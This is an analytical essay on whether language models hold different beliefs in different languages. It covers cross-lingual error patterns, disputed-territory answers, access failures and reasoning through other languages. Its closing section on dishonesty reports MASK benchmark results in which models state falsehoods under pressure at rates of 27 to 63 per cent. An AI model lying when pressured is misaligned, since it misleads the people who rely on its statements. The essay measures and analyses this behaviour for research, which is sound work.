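The paper calls errors unbiased, in the statistical sense, if the favourite stays the same and biased if it changes.

Model B's errors are unbiased. Its Swahili answers are what we get by multiplying its English scores by 0.2, which amounts to raising each English probability to the power 0.2 and rescaling:

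| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| English probability | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Raised to the power 0.2 | 0.990 | 0.496 | 0.457 |
| Divided by their total (1.943) | 0.509 | 0.255 | 0.235 |

The last row matches B's 51, 26 and 23 answers, so in effect B answers in Swahili as it would in English at five times the temperature. No change in temperature would turn model A's English answers into its Swahili ones. Changing the temperature multiplies all the scores by the same positive number, which never changes their order, and Sydney comes a distant second in English but first in Swahili.

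### What voting does

Suppose researchers ask each model the Swahili question several times and keep only the most common answer. This is the chance that the vote picks Canberra, with ties broken at random:

| Number of answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 51% |
| 10 | 18% | 75% |
| 100 | less than 1% | more than 99% |

With enough answers, voting selects the most common one. This corrects B's scattered errors, because B answers Canberra most often, but it makes A's mistake more certain, because A answers Sydney most often.

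Piratla and colleagues prove this in general. As response variance falls, the chance that a source answer and a target answer match rises if both languages have the same most likely answer and approaches zero if they don't. For single answers, the chance of a match between English and Swahili is about 50 per cent for B and 30 per cent for A. Voting is useful because it widens this modest difference.

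They also prove that if the favourite is shared, a model that is sure of its answer in the source language can't be too unsure in the target language. Let P be the probability of the favourite in the source language, m the number of possible answers, and γ the ratio aₜ/aₛ. The probability of the favourite in the target language is at least

1 / (1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − P)/P)^γ).

For model B, P is 0.95, m is 3 and γ is 0.2. The two factors are 2^0.8 = 1.741 and (0.05/0.95)^0.2 = 0.555, and their product is 0.966. The bound is therefore 1/1.966 = 0.509, which matches the actual figure to three decimal places. They match because the bound is exact when all the wrong answers are equally likely in the source language, and B's wrong answers in English are nearly equally likely.

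The guarantee is much weaker for open questions. With a hundred possible answers instead of three, and everything else the same, the bound falls from 0.509 to 0.04. A higher probability in English doesn't raise the bound much when γ is this small. With three answers and an English probability of 0.99, the bound is only 0.59.

### What each pattern shows about belief

Unbiased errors fit the one-belief view well, but a separate, weaker memory of the same fact, learned from Swahili text, would produce answers just like B's.

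Biased errors fit the separate-belief view, but a model would also make them if it misread *mji mkuu* or strongly associated Australia with Sydney. The model may still represent the right answer internally, as LLaMA2 seemed to represent "Ottawa" when it answered "Toronto".

The formal model also classifies errors only by which answer is most common, not by how large its lead is. If A had answered Sydney 36 times, Canberra 35 and Melbourne 29, its errors would still count as biased, but nobody would say it had a settled view. With 55 answers of "Sydney" out of a hundred, A is somewhere between having a settled view and having none. An answer should probably have a bigger lead than that to count as a belief.

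### Ten answers to every question

Piratla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on two sets of questions. ECLeKTic takes its questions from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one of twelve languages and translates each question into the other eleven. MMLU with mixup consists of multiple-choice questions whose answer options are in a random mixture of languages.

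They sampled ten answers to each question at the default temperature. The more of these answers they combined, the closer the target answers came to the source answers, in both sets and for all five models. They estimate that errors are unbiased for about 90 per cent of the examples in ECLeKTic and 95 per cent of those in MMLU with mixup.

One of their examples is a question about when Kreeda Bharti, an organisation with a Wikipedia page only in Hindi, was established. In Hindi, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the correct year, 1992, with high confidence. In other languages it was often wrong, but a hundred answers in each language were spread around 1992. The researchers argue that a model with no access to the fact outside Hindi would have guessed anything from 1500 BC to 2024.

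That range seems too generous. A model that could infer only that Kreeda Bharti was a modern Indian organisation would probably guess a year in the late twentieth century, and the average of such guesses might be close to 1992. The average could also be exactly right when every answer was 30 years out, as it would be if half the answers were 1962 and half were 2022.

The temperature results raise a similar doubt. At the default temperature, Gemini's answers averaged 1991.7, with a standard deviation of 8.4 years. At zero temperature, it always answered 1986. For the draining of Lake Fucino, which was completed in 1878, its answers averaged 1875 at the default temperature and were always 1870 at zero. In the formal model, zero temperature should return the favourite. If 1986 was the favourite, the error was biased by the paper's own definition, even though the average was right. The researchers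 suggest instead that lowering the temperature also changes the words the model writes before its answer. That may be so, since Gemini was reasoning before it answered. The researchers used repeated sampling for their main tests for this reason.

### What the 90 per cent covers

The two estimates cover all the questions, including those on which a model's answers agree in every language. Suppose a model has the same favourite answer in two languages for 900 of 1,000 questions, because it has learned those facts well. For each of the other 100, it has a settled answer in each language, but the two answers differ. A method that counts shared favourites would classify 90 per cent of the questions as unbiased, even though every divergent answer was settled.

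On ECLeKTic, the five models were between 4 and 13 percentage points less accurate in the target languages than in the source language. The 10 per cent of examples that the estimate leaves as biased could, in principle, account for most of that gap. A better figure here would be the share of unbiased errors among only the answers that differ between languages.

The scoring also makes settled differences look smaller. When the favourites differ in MMLU with mixup, the method counts only how much less probable the source favourite is in the target condition, rather than a full mismatch. Model A's question about Australia would count as a mismatch of 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. An estimate of 95 per cent could therefore occur even if nearly 8 per cent of questions were like A's.

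ECLeKTic's answers are free text, so the researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, they measured the distance between the average embedding of the source answers and that of the answers in the other eleven languages. They counted the question as unbiased if this distance was about as small as the distance between answers that were all correct.

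This test is not very sensitive. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both Australian cities, so their embeddings are probably close. Correct answers in different languages are also some distance apart, and the researchers found that the script often dominated the two main directions in which embeddings varied. A small difference in meaning could easily be smaller than that distance. If a model had a settled wrong answer in only one of the eleven languages, averaging would also reduce its effect to an eleventh.

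The best evidence comes from the roughly 18 per cent of ECLeKTic questions that ask for a year, because a program can compare years exactly. Accuracy on these questions in the target languages rose as the researchers combined more answers. With ten answers, it was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy in the source language for three of four models. This result concerns the gap between source and target accuracy, so questions answered correctly in every language don't inflate it. A small gap could remain undetected, but scatter seems to explain much of the difference for questions that ask for a year.

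Agreement between languages also rose with the model's confidence in the source language, as we would expect from the bound. This is weaker support, because the facts a model knows best may also have appeared in more languages in its training data. It also doesn't help distinguish models A and B, which are equally confident in English.

Some of the errors that remained biased came from bad translations. One Chinese translation changed the name of a festival from "Rock Basement" to "Rock Cellar", and the model answered correctly once the researchers restored the name. It therefore makes sense to check the translation before attributing a settled wrong answer to a belief.

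### Adding translations and borrowing names

Voting isn't the only way to reduce scatter. Piratla and colleagues also gave the models each question together with up to five translations of it, and asked for one answer. They left out translations in the source language's script, so that the original question couldn't slip in as a hint. With five translations, the results on ECLeKTic were as follows (accuracy in per cent):

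| Model | Target languages, question alone | Target languages, with translations | Gap to source before | Gap to source after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.0 | 54.5 | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.9 | 63.7 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.3 | 41.5 | 3.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 58.6 | 62.5 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.9 | 42.9 | 13.4 | 8.5 |

With extra translations, the share of cases in which a model was right in both the source and the target language rose by 3.5 to 12 points. The researchers take this as further evidence that the errors are unbiased. But besides reducing scatter, an extra translation may give a better cue for the fact or clear up an ambiguity. An access failure that produces a settled wrong answer could therefore improve too.

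The gains also depended on the languages. When the researchers asked questions that originated in Hebrew in Indonesian, or the reverse, the translations made four of six models worse, and GPT-5's score fell from 46.6 to 31.0. The paper describes its results for different language pairs as consistent with the main finding. These numbers are hard to reconcile with that description, though they may be noisy because they cover only two languages.

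In a separate test on Gemini 2.0 models, the researchers asked questions in the target language but kept names written as in the source language. This closed 60 to 70 per cent of the gap, and the rest was not statistically significant, so much of the problem seems to be recognising names. Lack of exposure to a name in the relevant script doesn't fully explain this. "Pavagadh", a site in India, appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, yet models could answer correctly in almost every language when asked which part of a goddess's body fell there.

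ECLeKTic's twelve languages don't include Swahili or any other African language. MMLU with mixup covers English and four other European languages. Piratla and colleagues say that their analysis may apply only to the languages they tested and others that are well represented in the training text. They also leave open why answers scatter more in target languages, though they wonder whether models learn to vary their answers because texts in different languages contradict one another.

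### Where the texts disagree

If that is right, settled differences should be more likely on matters where each language has its own version of the facts, such as territorial disputes. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) wrote questions about 251 disputed territories in the languages of the countries that claim them. GPT-4 answered that Crimea belongs to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian.

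For territories that one country clearly controls, GPT-4 named that country 77 per cent of the time in the country's own language and 63 per cent of the time in its rivals' languages. Telling the model to answer as a UN peacekeeper halved the gap to 7 points, and telling it to answer as a citizen of the country whose language was being used widened it to 20. We would expect this if the language were one of several clues to whose view the model should give. But the study took one answer per question at zero temperature, so it can't show whether the model favoured its answer on Crimea, for example, by 95 to 5 in each language or by only 51 to 49.

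A model's answer doesn't always favour the country whose language the question is in. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) reports that GPT-4o assigned the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim, to China when asked in Chinese and to Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese, English, Malay or Tagalog, even though the Philippines also claims them. When the model was first given documents in English, its answers in Chinese changed to Vietnam too, although most of the documents didn't favour any claimant. This suggests that its original answers in Chinese didn't reflect a firm belief.

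*Same question, different history* tested disputed inventions by putting every question to 11 models five times, in 12 languages. The models named Alexander Popov in 85 per cent of their Russian answers about the invention of radio and 48 per cent of those in other languages. But fewer than 1 per cent of the answers about radio presented a single inventor as settled fact, and the models usually said that the credit was disputed. The language therefore mostly changed whom they mentioned, and answers that mention different people needn't contradict each other.

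### One sentence in two scripts

The clearest settled split concerns Taiwan, which has its own government and which the People's Republic of China claims. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), Ko, an academic and member of Taiwan's parliament, asked models whether statements about Taiwan's status were true. Ko presented the statements in English, in Traditional Chinese characters (used in Taiwan) and in Simplified characters (used in mainland China). A program converted one Chinese script to the other character by character, leaving the words unchanged.

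These are the probabilities that Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a heavily compressed model from the American company Nvidia, said yes to two versions of the same claim:

| Statement | Simplified | Traditional | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| The Republic of China (Taiwan) is part of the People's Republic of China | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

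The figures are averages over three ways of asking for a yes or no. As a check, Ko sampled 20 answers to each prompt, and the majority answer always agreed with the probabilities. On comparable statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, the script made almost no difference, so the model had no general trouble with Simplified Chinese.

The answers in the first row are as settled as they would be if the model held separate beliefs. Voting would reinforce "yes" in Simplified Chinese and "no" in the other two columns. But the second row counts against a settled belief, because using Taiwan's official name changes the Simplified answer from "yes" to "no". The model is not fully coherent in Traditional Chinese either. It rejected both the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic and the statement that it is not, giving "yes" a probability of only 0.12 for the second. The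 model seems to respond consistently to each sentence without having a stable view on whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic.

A simpler explanation is the training text. In 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found that passages about Taiwan written in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those written in Traditional characters. A model that only imitates likely authors would therefore answer differently in each script, as those who doubt that models have beliefs predict.

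Not every model shows such a split. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a Chinese model, affirmed the first statement with a probability of at least 0.90 in all three columns. An earlier study, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026), put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Traditional Chinese and English. It reports that 15 answered differently by language, but its own table shows identical results in both languages for five models, including GPT-5.2, which leaves 12. With only ten questions, the difference was statistically significant for just one model, DeepSeek Chat, which passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English and none the other way. An exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives a probability of 0.125 for a split that uneven, so even this difference could be due to chance.

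### Two documents that disagree

It is hard to know what a model's training text contains about Taiwan, and in what proportions. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, avoided this problem by putting the conflicting accounts in the prompt. They gave each model two Wikipedia pages on the same subject, one in English and the other in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They altered one fact in the English page, such as a date or a name, then asked about that fact in each language. To keep stored knowledge out of the results, they used only facts newer than the model's training text that the model got wrong without the pages.

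All eight models tended to follow the page in the language of the question. On average, they gave the version on the other-language page 55.7 percentage points more often when asked in that language than when asked in English. When the researchers swapped the two versions, so that the English page had the original fact, the preference reversed. GPT-5.5 then gave the original fact in 76.5 per cent of its answers to English questions and 20.4 per cent of its answers to questions in the other language.

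When the English page lacked the fact, the five closed models, including GPT-5.5, found it in the other page about equally well whichever language the question was in. The three small open models did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English. So for the stronger models, at least, the question's language made a large difference only when the pages conflicted.

Ki and colleagues tested how models use documents they are given, which may differ from how they use facts stored in their weights. They also scored only one answer per question, so the results show a strong preference across thousands of questions but not how stable any single answer is. Still, when a model has two conflicting accounts available, the language of the question can determine which one it uses. If a model had learned two accounts of Taiwan's status in training, a similar preference could produce the split that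 Ko found, even with no barrier between the languages.

This preference may also be fairly easy to change. Further training on a small set of examples reduced it in the three open models from about 60 points to less than 5, and the improvement carried over to the swapped pages.

If model A settles on "Sydney" as Australia's capital, a preference between conflicting accounts is unlikely to be the reason, because Australia's capital, unlike the status of Crimea or Taiwan, is not in dispute.

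## Telling a missing fact from a blocked one

A wrong answer in Swahili may mean that the model never learned the fact, that it misunderstood the question, that it found the answer but couldn't put it into Swahili, or that access failed. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one part of the task at a time:

| Possible cause | Test | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is missing | Ask in every language the model handles | It does no better than guessing in any of them |
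| The model misunderstands the question | Have it translate the question, or give it a Swahili text that contains the answer | The translation is wrong, or it can't find the answer in the text |
| The model can't word the answer | Ask in Swahili but accept an answer in English | The errors disappear |
| Access fails | Have it reason in another language, without outside information | The right answer appears, and the model passes the other tests |

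For model A, the 95 correct answers in English rule out the first cause. The third is unlikely because "Canberra" has the same spelling in Swahili. That leaves a misunderstanding or an access failure. Real models are harder to diagnose because one model can have all four problems, and a test for one often detects another.

### Right in both languages, in one or in neither

*INCLUDE-2.0* gives a broad measure of how often answers diverge. It contains over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from school, university and professional exams, and GPT-5.5 translated each one into English. The table covers questions about a particular region, such as its laws, history or customs. The study reports the two middle columns, and the other two follow from its accuracy figures (all in per cent, with every language counting equally):

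| Model | Right in both | Right in the original language only | Right in English only | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65 | 14 | 4 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65 | 12 | 4 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61 | 12 | 7 | 20 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 53 | 12 | 8 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20 | 13 | 24 | 43 |

The three strongest models in the table answered correctly in exactly one language on 16 to 18 per cent of the questions. Their answers must have differed between languages more often than that, because two different wrong answers count as "neither".

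Some of these differences are due to luck. With four options, a model that guesses separately in each language will be right in exactly one of them 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 37.5 per cent of the time, which is close to Llama's 37. (Llama did know some answers, since guessing would make it right in both languages only 6 per cent of the time.) But luck should favour neither language, so it can explain at most about 4 points in each of Gemini's middle columns. The other 10 points come either from a real advantage for the original language or from something lost in the English translations.

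The four leading commercial models had the reverse of model A's problem. On regional questions, all four did better in the original language than in English, by 4 to 10 points, while 18 of the 20 open models did better in English. So a strong model that gets a local fact wrong in English may still be able to give it in the local language.

The questions that models get wrong in both languages are the best place to look for missing facts. *INCLUDE-2.0* found that 23 models, taken as a group, did no better than chance in either language on 13.6 per cent of questions about fixed regional facts. The figure was 34 per cent for Ghana and 30 per cent for Nigeria. But missing facts don't explain all of these failures. A model that lacks a fact should still guess right a quarter of the time, and on about half of these Ghanaian questions the models did significantly worse than that. Either the models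 share a misleading association, as with Sydney, or the answer key is wrong.

### Subtracting the effect of fluency

A model that is right in English and wrong in another language may simply be bad at that language. *INCLUDE-2.0* took the questions that each model answered correctly in English and counted how many it got wrong in the original language, both for regional questions and for questions with no regional content, such as mathematics and physics. Llama 3.1-8B got 57.5 per cent of these regional questions wrong and 54.2 per cent of the others. For Gemini, the figures were 9.3 and 10.5 per cent. The error rate on regional questions was never more than 5.8 points higher than on the others, so most of the regional errors seem to come from a general difficulty with the language.

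Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, applied the same kind of subtraction to about 80 models and 13 languages (not including Swahili). They compared questions about local culture with culturally neutral ones, and asked both kinds in the local language and in English:

LocalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on local questions

GlobalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on neutral questions

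KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

Subtracting raw accuracies would be misleading, because one set of questions may be harder than the other. The researchers instead estimated an ability for each model, language and type of question, and a difficulty for each question, so that

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty.

They assumed that translation leaves a question's difficulty unchanged, so difficulty cancels out when they compare two languages. The average GlobalGap was −0.79. On this scale, a model with a 50 per cent chance of answering a neutral question in the local language would have about a 69 per cent chance in English.

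The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98 per cent of model-language pairs. For Telugu and Nepali, for example, the average LocalGap was −0.27, so models did slightly better on local questions in English. But the GlobalGap was −1.22, which gives a KnowledgeGap of −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can access local knowledge more easily in the local language, but that their weak command of the language hides this advantage.

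The result supports the idea of access failure, but the subtraction may not isolate it. The neutral questions are translations of exam questions from Global-MMLU, which is based on an English-language test. Models probably learned many of the answers in English, and may find them easier to retrieve in English for that reason. Let f be the advantage of being more fluent in English, e the advantage of asking in English for facts learned in English, and c the advantage of asking in the local language for local facts. Then

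GlobalGap = −f − e

LocalGap = −f + c

KnowledgeGap = c + e.

A positive KnowledgeGap shows that asking in the language in which the model learned the fact helps, but it doesn't measure how much of the benefit is specific to local facts. A negative GlobalGap doesn't measure fluency alone, either. This matters for model A, which probably learned about Canberra mainly from English text. Its poor Swahili would be part of f and its access failure part of e, and a neutral set of questions would measure the two together. The same objection applies to the subtraction in *INCLUDE-2.0*, because a model also has to retrieve facts to answer a physics question.

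Models with extra training in one language give some further evidence that fluency in a language differs from access to local facts. Zhang and colleagues tested five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five answered local questions better in their adapted language than in English. On average, their LocalGap was 0.52 higher than that of general models in the same languages, but their KnowledgeGap was only 0.17 higher, and for Persian and Arabic it was slightly lower. The training seems to have improved these models' command of the language more than their access to local facts.

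### Answers from a supplied text

Another way to separate understanding from recall is to give the model a text that contains the answer. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (August 2026), da Silva and Eicher gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the same articles in English and 17 other languages. The questions and answers were always in English, so a lower score on the Swahili articles could not be due to a missing fact or to trouble wording the answer in Swahili.

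The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer. On questions that required some inference, the models averaged 0.456 with English articles. With articles in 16 target languages, they averaged 0.078 less, a drop of about 17 per cent. They did better with Swahili than with most of these languages, scoring about 0.41, a drop of 10 per cent. That was slightly better than with Portuguese, which has far more text online.

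Even these drops may exaggerate how much the models failed to understand. A model that reads an English article can copy its wording, which is likely to match the reference answer, while one that reads Swahili has to translate and may lose points for a good synonym. The scores fit this explanation, since the average gap was 0.242 on questions about a detail stated in the text but only 0.044 on questions about its purpose or central argument. Some of the loss is probably real, though. When human judges compared two answers from the same model, they chose the one based on the better-resourced language in 62 per cent of the cases where they had a preference.

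Da Silva and Eicher also asked four of the models 36 of the questions without any article, and the average score was 0.285. Adding the article raised the score by 0.147 when it was in English, by 0.090 when it was in Swahili, and by only 0.006 when it was in Fon, a language of Benin. The check was small, but it suggests that these models could hardly read Fon. If such a model gives a wrong answer to a question in Fon, we don't need a blocked fact or a separate belief to explain it.

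A model that can follow a whole article in Swahili can probably understand a short question about Australia's capital. But an article usually contains several clues to the meaning of an unfamiliar phrase, whereas the question depends entirely on *mji mkuu* ("capital city"), so it would still be worth asking model A to translate the question.

### Reasoning through another language

If the model understands the question, researchers can try to recover the fact by having it reason in another language. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues tried this in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) on six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. They gave the models no outside information, so a correct answer had to come from what the model had learned or from luck.

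The questions covered 17 languages and came from two sets. CLIKE, which Ifergan and colleagues built for their editing experiments, contains general facts about subjects that Wikipedia covers in every language tested. ECLeKTic is the set that Piratla and colleagues used, with facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one of its languages. The instructions were always in the language of the question. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the gain over a direct answer in brackets:

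| What the model did | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 54.6 | 38.4 |
| Reasoned in the language of the question | 62.1 (+7.5) | 44.6 (+6.2) |
| Translated the question into English, answered, and translated back | 66.2 (+11.6) | 47.6 (+9.2) |
| Considered where the fact came from, then chose a language | 70.4 (+15.8) | 53.1 (+14.7) |

These gains are in percentage points, although the paper writes them with a per cent sign. In relative terms, considering the fact's origin raised the number of correct answers by 29 per cent on CLIKE and 38 per cent on ECLeKTic. Diskind and colleagues found improvements in all six models but don't say which model these figures describe.

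The results for Japanese look very much like access failure. On CLIKE, the model got 39 per cent of Japanese questions right when it answered directly, 53 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese, and 67 per cent when it first translated the question into English. It also got about 67 per cent of English questions right when it answered directly, so translating closed most of the gap between the two languages. The model had to understand the Japanese questions to translate them, so misunderstanding can't explain many of the errors that translation corrected.

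Diskind and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the change of language, not to the extra reasoning. Their comparison doesn't fully separate the two, because thinking about where a fact comes from can narrow down the answer in any language. For example, the model was asked in Italian where Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. It answered the University of Buenos Aires when it went through English. When it first considered the origin, it noted that he was probably from a Spanish-speaking country such as Argentina, switched to Spanish and correctly answered the National University of La Plata. A fairer control would have the model consider the origin and then continue in Italian. Still, considering the origin can explain only part of the gain, because when the model chose a language without doing so first, accuracy was just as high on CLIKE and only about three points lower on ECLeKTic.

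In another of their examples, the model's problem was recognising a name more than recalling a fact. Someone asked it in Japanese which company built the Preconsa district. When the model translated the question into English, it wrote "Prikon district" and found nothing. When it switched to Spanish, it recognised the name and answered that a company called PRECONSA had built it. The answer is obvious once the model has the name right.

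English is not always the best language to reason in, either. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, asked models about Chinese, Korean and Arab facts. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite correctly answered 78 per cent of the questions about Korean facts in Korean and 68 per cent in English translation. Its score on the Korean versions fell to 75 when it was told to think in English. Telling it to think in Korean about the English versions, and to answer in English, raised its score to 69, closing less than two points of the ten-point gap. The instruction may have had little effect on how the model processed the question, or the translation may have left out something the model needed.

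Changing the language of reasoning also makes answers more consistent. Diskind and colleagues found that answers to the same question in two languages agreed 50 per cent of the time when the model answered directly, and 71 per cent when it chose which language to reason in. Higher accuracy would account for a rise to 66 per cent, because correct answers agree with each other. The rest of the rise probably came mostly from matching wrong answers. We would expect this if the model now looked for the answer in the same way whatever the language of the question, whether or not it found the right one.

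### Thirteen chances to be right

Diskind and colleagues also had the model attempt each question once through every language in the set. At least one attempt was right for 86 per cent of the questions on CLIKE and 79 per cent on ECLeKTic. They take this to show that the method reaches the stored fact in the vast majority of cases, but warn that such scores may be inflated.

Their own control suggests that the inflation is large. A single attempt in the language of the question was right 62 per cent of the time on CLIKE and 45 per cent on ECLeKTic. With thirteen attempts in that language, at least one was right 76 per cent of the time on CLIKE and 72 per cent on ECLeKTic. Repeated attempts in the same language therefore produced most of the increase, and the other languages added about ten points on CLIKE and eight on ECLeKTic.

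Repeated attempts also reward guessing. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance of at least one success in thirteen is

1 − (1 − p)^13.

If a model has narrowed an answer down to ten possibilities and picks one at random each time, it will name the right one at least once in thirteen attempts about 75 per cent of the time. Model A answers "Canberra" 30 times in a hundred in Swahili, so this measure would credit it with the right answer 99 per cent of the time. But it would also name Melbourne at least once 88 per cent of the time, and that wouldn't show that it had stored Melbourne as the capital.

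A right answer among thirteen is also of little use if the model can't identify it. A majority vote across the languages was 72 per cent accurate on CLIKE, well below 86 per cent. To estimate how much a model has stored, it is safer to count only facts that it gives consistently in at least one language, and to compare languages using the same number of attempts.

### What a recovered answer proves

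Suppose model A reliably answers "Canberra" when someone asks in Swahili and tells it to reason in English. Then the fact isn't missing, A can translate the question, and the system as a whole can reach the answer.

All the views about A's beliefs can accept this result. On the one-belief view, English reasoning provides a better cue for the single stored fact. On the separate-belief view, the instruction makes A consult its English beliefs. If A is an in-between believer, the result adds one more disposition to the pattern. A sceptic can say that English reasoning leads the model to continue as a different kind of writer.

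This test relies heavily on the instruction to use English, so a more revealing one is whether A uses the fact in Swahili without being told how. Someone could ask in Swahili how far it is by road from Melbourne to the capital of Australia. Canberra is about 660 kilometres away and Sydney about 880, so the answer would show which city A was treating as the capital, even if A named neither. Researchers would first have to check that A gives both distances correctly in Swahili when the cities are named, and then ask the question many times in different wordings.

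If A nearly always gave the distance to Canberra, the fact would be guiding its reasoning in Swahili even though it usually answers "Sydney" when asked directly, and the separate-belief view would be hard to defend. If A nearly always gave the distance to Sydney, it would be treating Sydney as the capital for more than one purpose, as we would expect if it had a separate Swahili belief. This result would be less decisive, because the word for "capital" could trigger the same misleading association in both questions. If the distances were as mixed as A's direct answers, the test would not favour either view.

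If a model reasons before it answers, researchers should also read the reasoning, because A might translate the Swahili question into English without being told to. Its English knowledge would then be part of how it normally answers in Swahili, and it would make less sense to say that A has separate beliefs in the two languages. Each test should start in a new conversation so that A can't copy an answer it has already worked out in English.

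## Whether language-dependent answers are dishonest

A Swahili speaker asks model A for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney". Later she learns that it nearly always answers "Canberra" in English. She might well feel that it lied to her, since it seems to have had the right answer. Whether it lied depends on what A believes and on what counts as a lie.

### What a lie requires

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that you believe is false, with the intention that they believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner lied by this definition. Someone who says something false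 but believes it has not lied, so the fact that "Sydney" is false doesn't show that A lied.

*The MASK Benchmark* uses nearly the same definition. A model lies if it makes a statement that differs from its belief, with the intent of causing someone to accept the statement as true. The benchmark takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nothing is pushing it to deceive, provided that this answer agrees with its answers to related questions. Each of its 1,500 scenarios goes through these steps:

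1. A prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a grant proposal or a press statement.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same matter three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter, two more questions approach it indirectly.
3. Another language model reduces each reply to a definite claim, such as a figure for the American poverty rate.
4. If the neutral answers disagree, the model has "no belief" on the matter. Otherwise, a program compares the belief with the statement made under pressure and records a lie if they differ.

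Among ten well-known models of the time, the rate of lying ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its reply matched their label in 84 per cent of cases.

None of these steps checks for an intention to mislead. The scenarios are supposed to provide that, since a false figure in a grant proposal is likely to mislead its readers. But an ordinary question about Australia gives A no reason to mislead anyone.

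### One model, four verdicts

Suppose researchers set intention aside and apply the comparison to A's ordinary answers. At a temperature of zero, A always says "Canberra" in English and "Sydney" in Swahili. If they question A in Swahili to elicit its belief, they find that it believes Sydney is the capital, so its Swahili answer is sincere but wrong. If they elicit the belief in English instead, the same Swahili answer contradicts it and counts as a lie.

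The result is messier if A's answers vary as they did in the original hundred questions. The chance that three neutral answers all agree is then

English: 0.95³ + 0.03³ + 0.02³ ≈ 0.86

Swahili: 0.30³ + 0.55³ + 0.15³ ≈ 0.20.

If we compare each belief with one further answer, we get these verdicts (in per cent, rounded):

| Language of the belief questions | Language of the statement | Honest | Lie | No belief |
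|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 81 | 4 | 14 |
| English | Swahili | 26 | 60 | 14 |
| Swahili | Swahili | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Swahili | English | 3 | 17 | 80 |

In the last row, nearly all the answers counted as lies are the correct answer, "Canberra". In the third row, A seems to lie in about half the cases where it has a recorded belief, but this is only the usual variation in its Swahili answers.

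A Swahili version of the benchmark would also overstate A's honesty. The benchmark counts a lie only where it has recorded a belief, so it could count lies in at most 20 per cent of cases, however much pressure the scenarios applied. The main honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, so A would score at least 80 per cent. The researchers also calculated a version that leaves out cases without a consistent belief, which would be fairer for comparing languages.

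### What each view implies

People can say something they believe is false without lying. So A may not be lying even on the one-belief view, where it seems most dishonest because it believes that Canberra is the capital and says otherwise. Pepp's *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think is False* describes an anxious dinner host who knows that his guest Isaac is a vegetarian. He sees the others repeatedly fail to pass Isaac the steak, and says, "Isaac might like some meat." He may even be reminding himself at that moment that Isaac doesn't eat meat, but he is too flustered to connect the two thoughts.

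Pepp concludes that believing one thing and saying the opposite isn't enough for lying. A liar speaks against their own mind, which requires a close connection between the statement and the thinking behind it. If A says "Sydney" because the Swahili question failed to bring out the fact about Canberra, that fact plays no part in producing the answer, so the answer is a slip, like the host's remark.

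Knowledge editing could help test this. Suppose researchers edit A's stored fact so that A names Sydney as the capital in English, and the edit also changes whatever A uses in Swahili. If A had been saying "Sydney" in Swahili because it was false, it should now name another city. If its retrieval had been failing, it should say "Sydney" at least as often as before. The test would miss some liars, however. Pepp distinguishes people who aim to say something false from people who want to say a particular thing and don't mind that it is false. A man who falsely boasts that he got a doctorate at ten would be delighted if it were true, and would still say it.

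If A has a separate belief for each language, both its answers are sincere, and the Swahili one is simply mistaken. One could object that A then believes both that Canberra is the capital and that Sydney is, so each answer contradicts one of its beliefs. Pepp discusses a similar case, in which a British professor has weighed the evidence and judges that foreign degrees are as good as British ones, but acts as though British degrees were the best when she hires. If having a contrary belief made a statement untruthful, she would be untruthful even when she stated her considered judgement, which seems wrong to Pepp. It would be just as odd to call A untruthful for saying "Canberra" in English.

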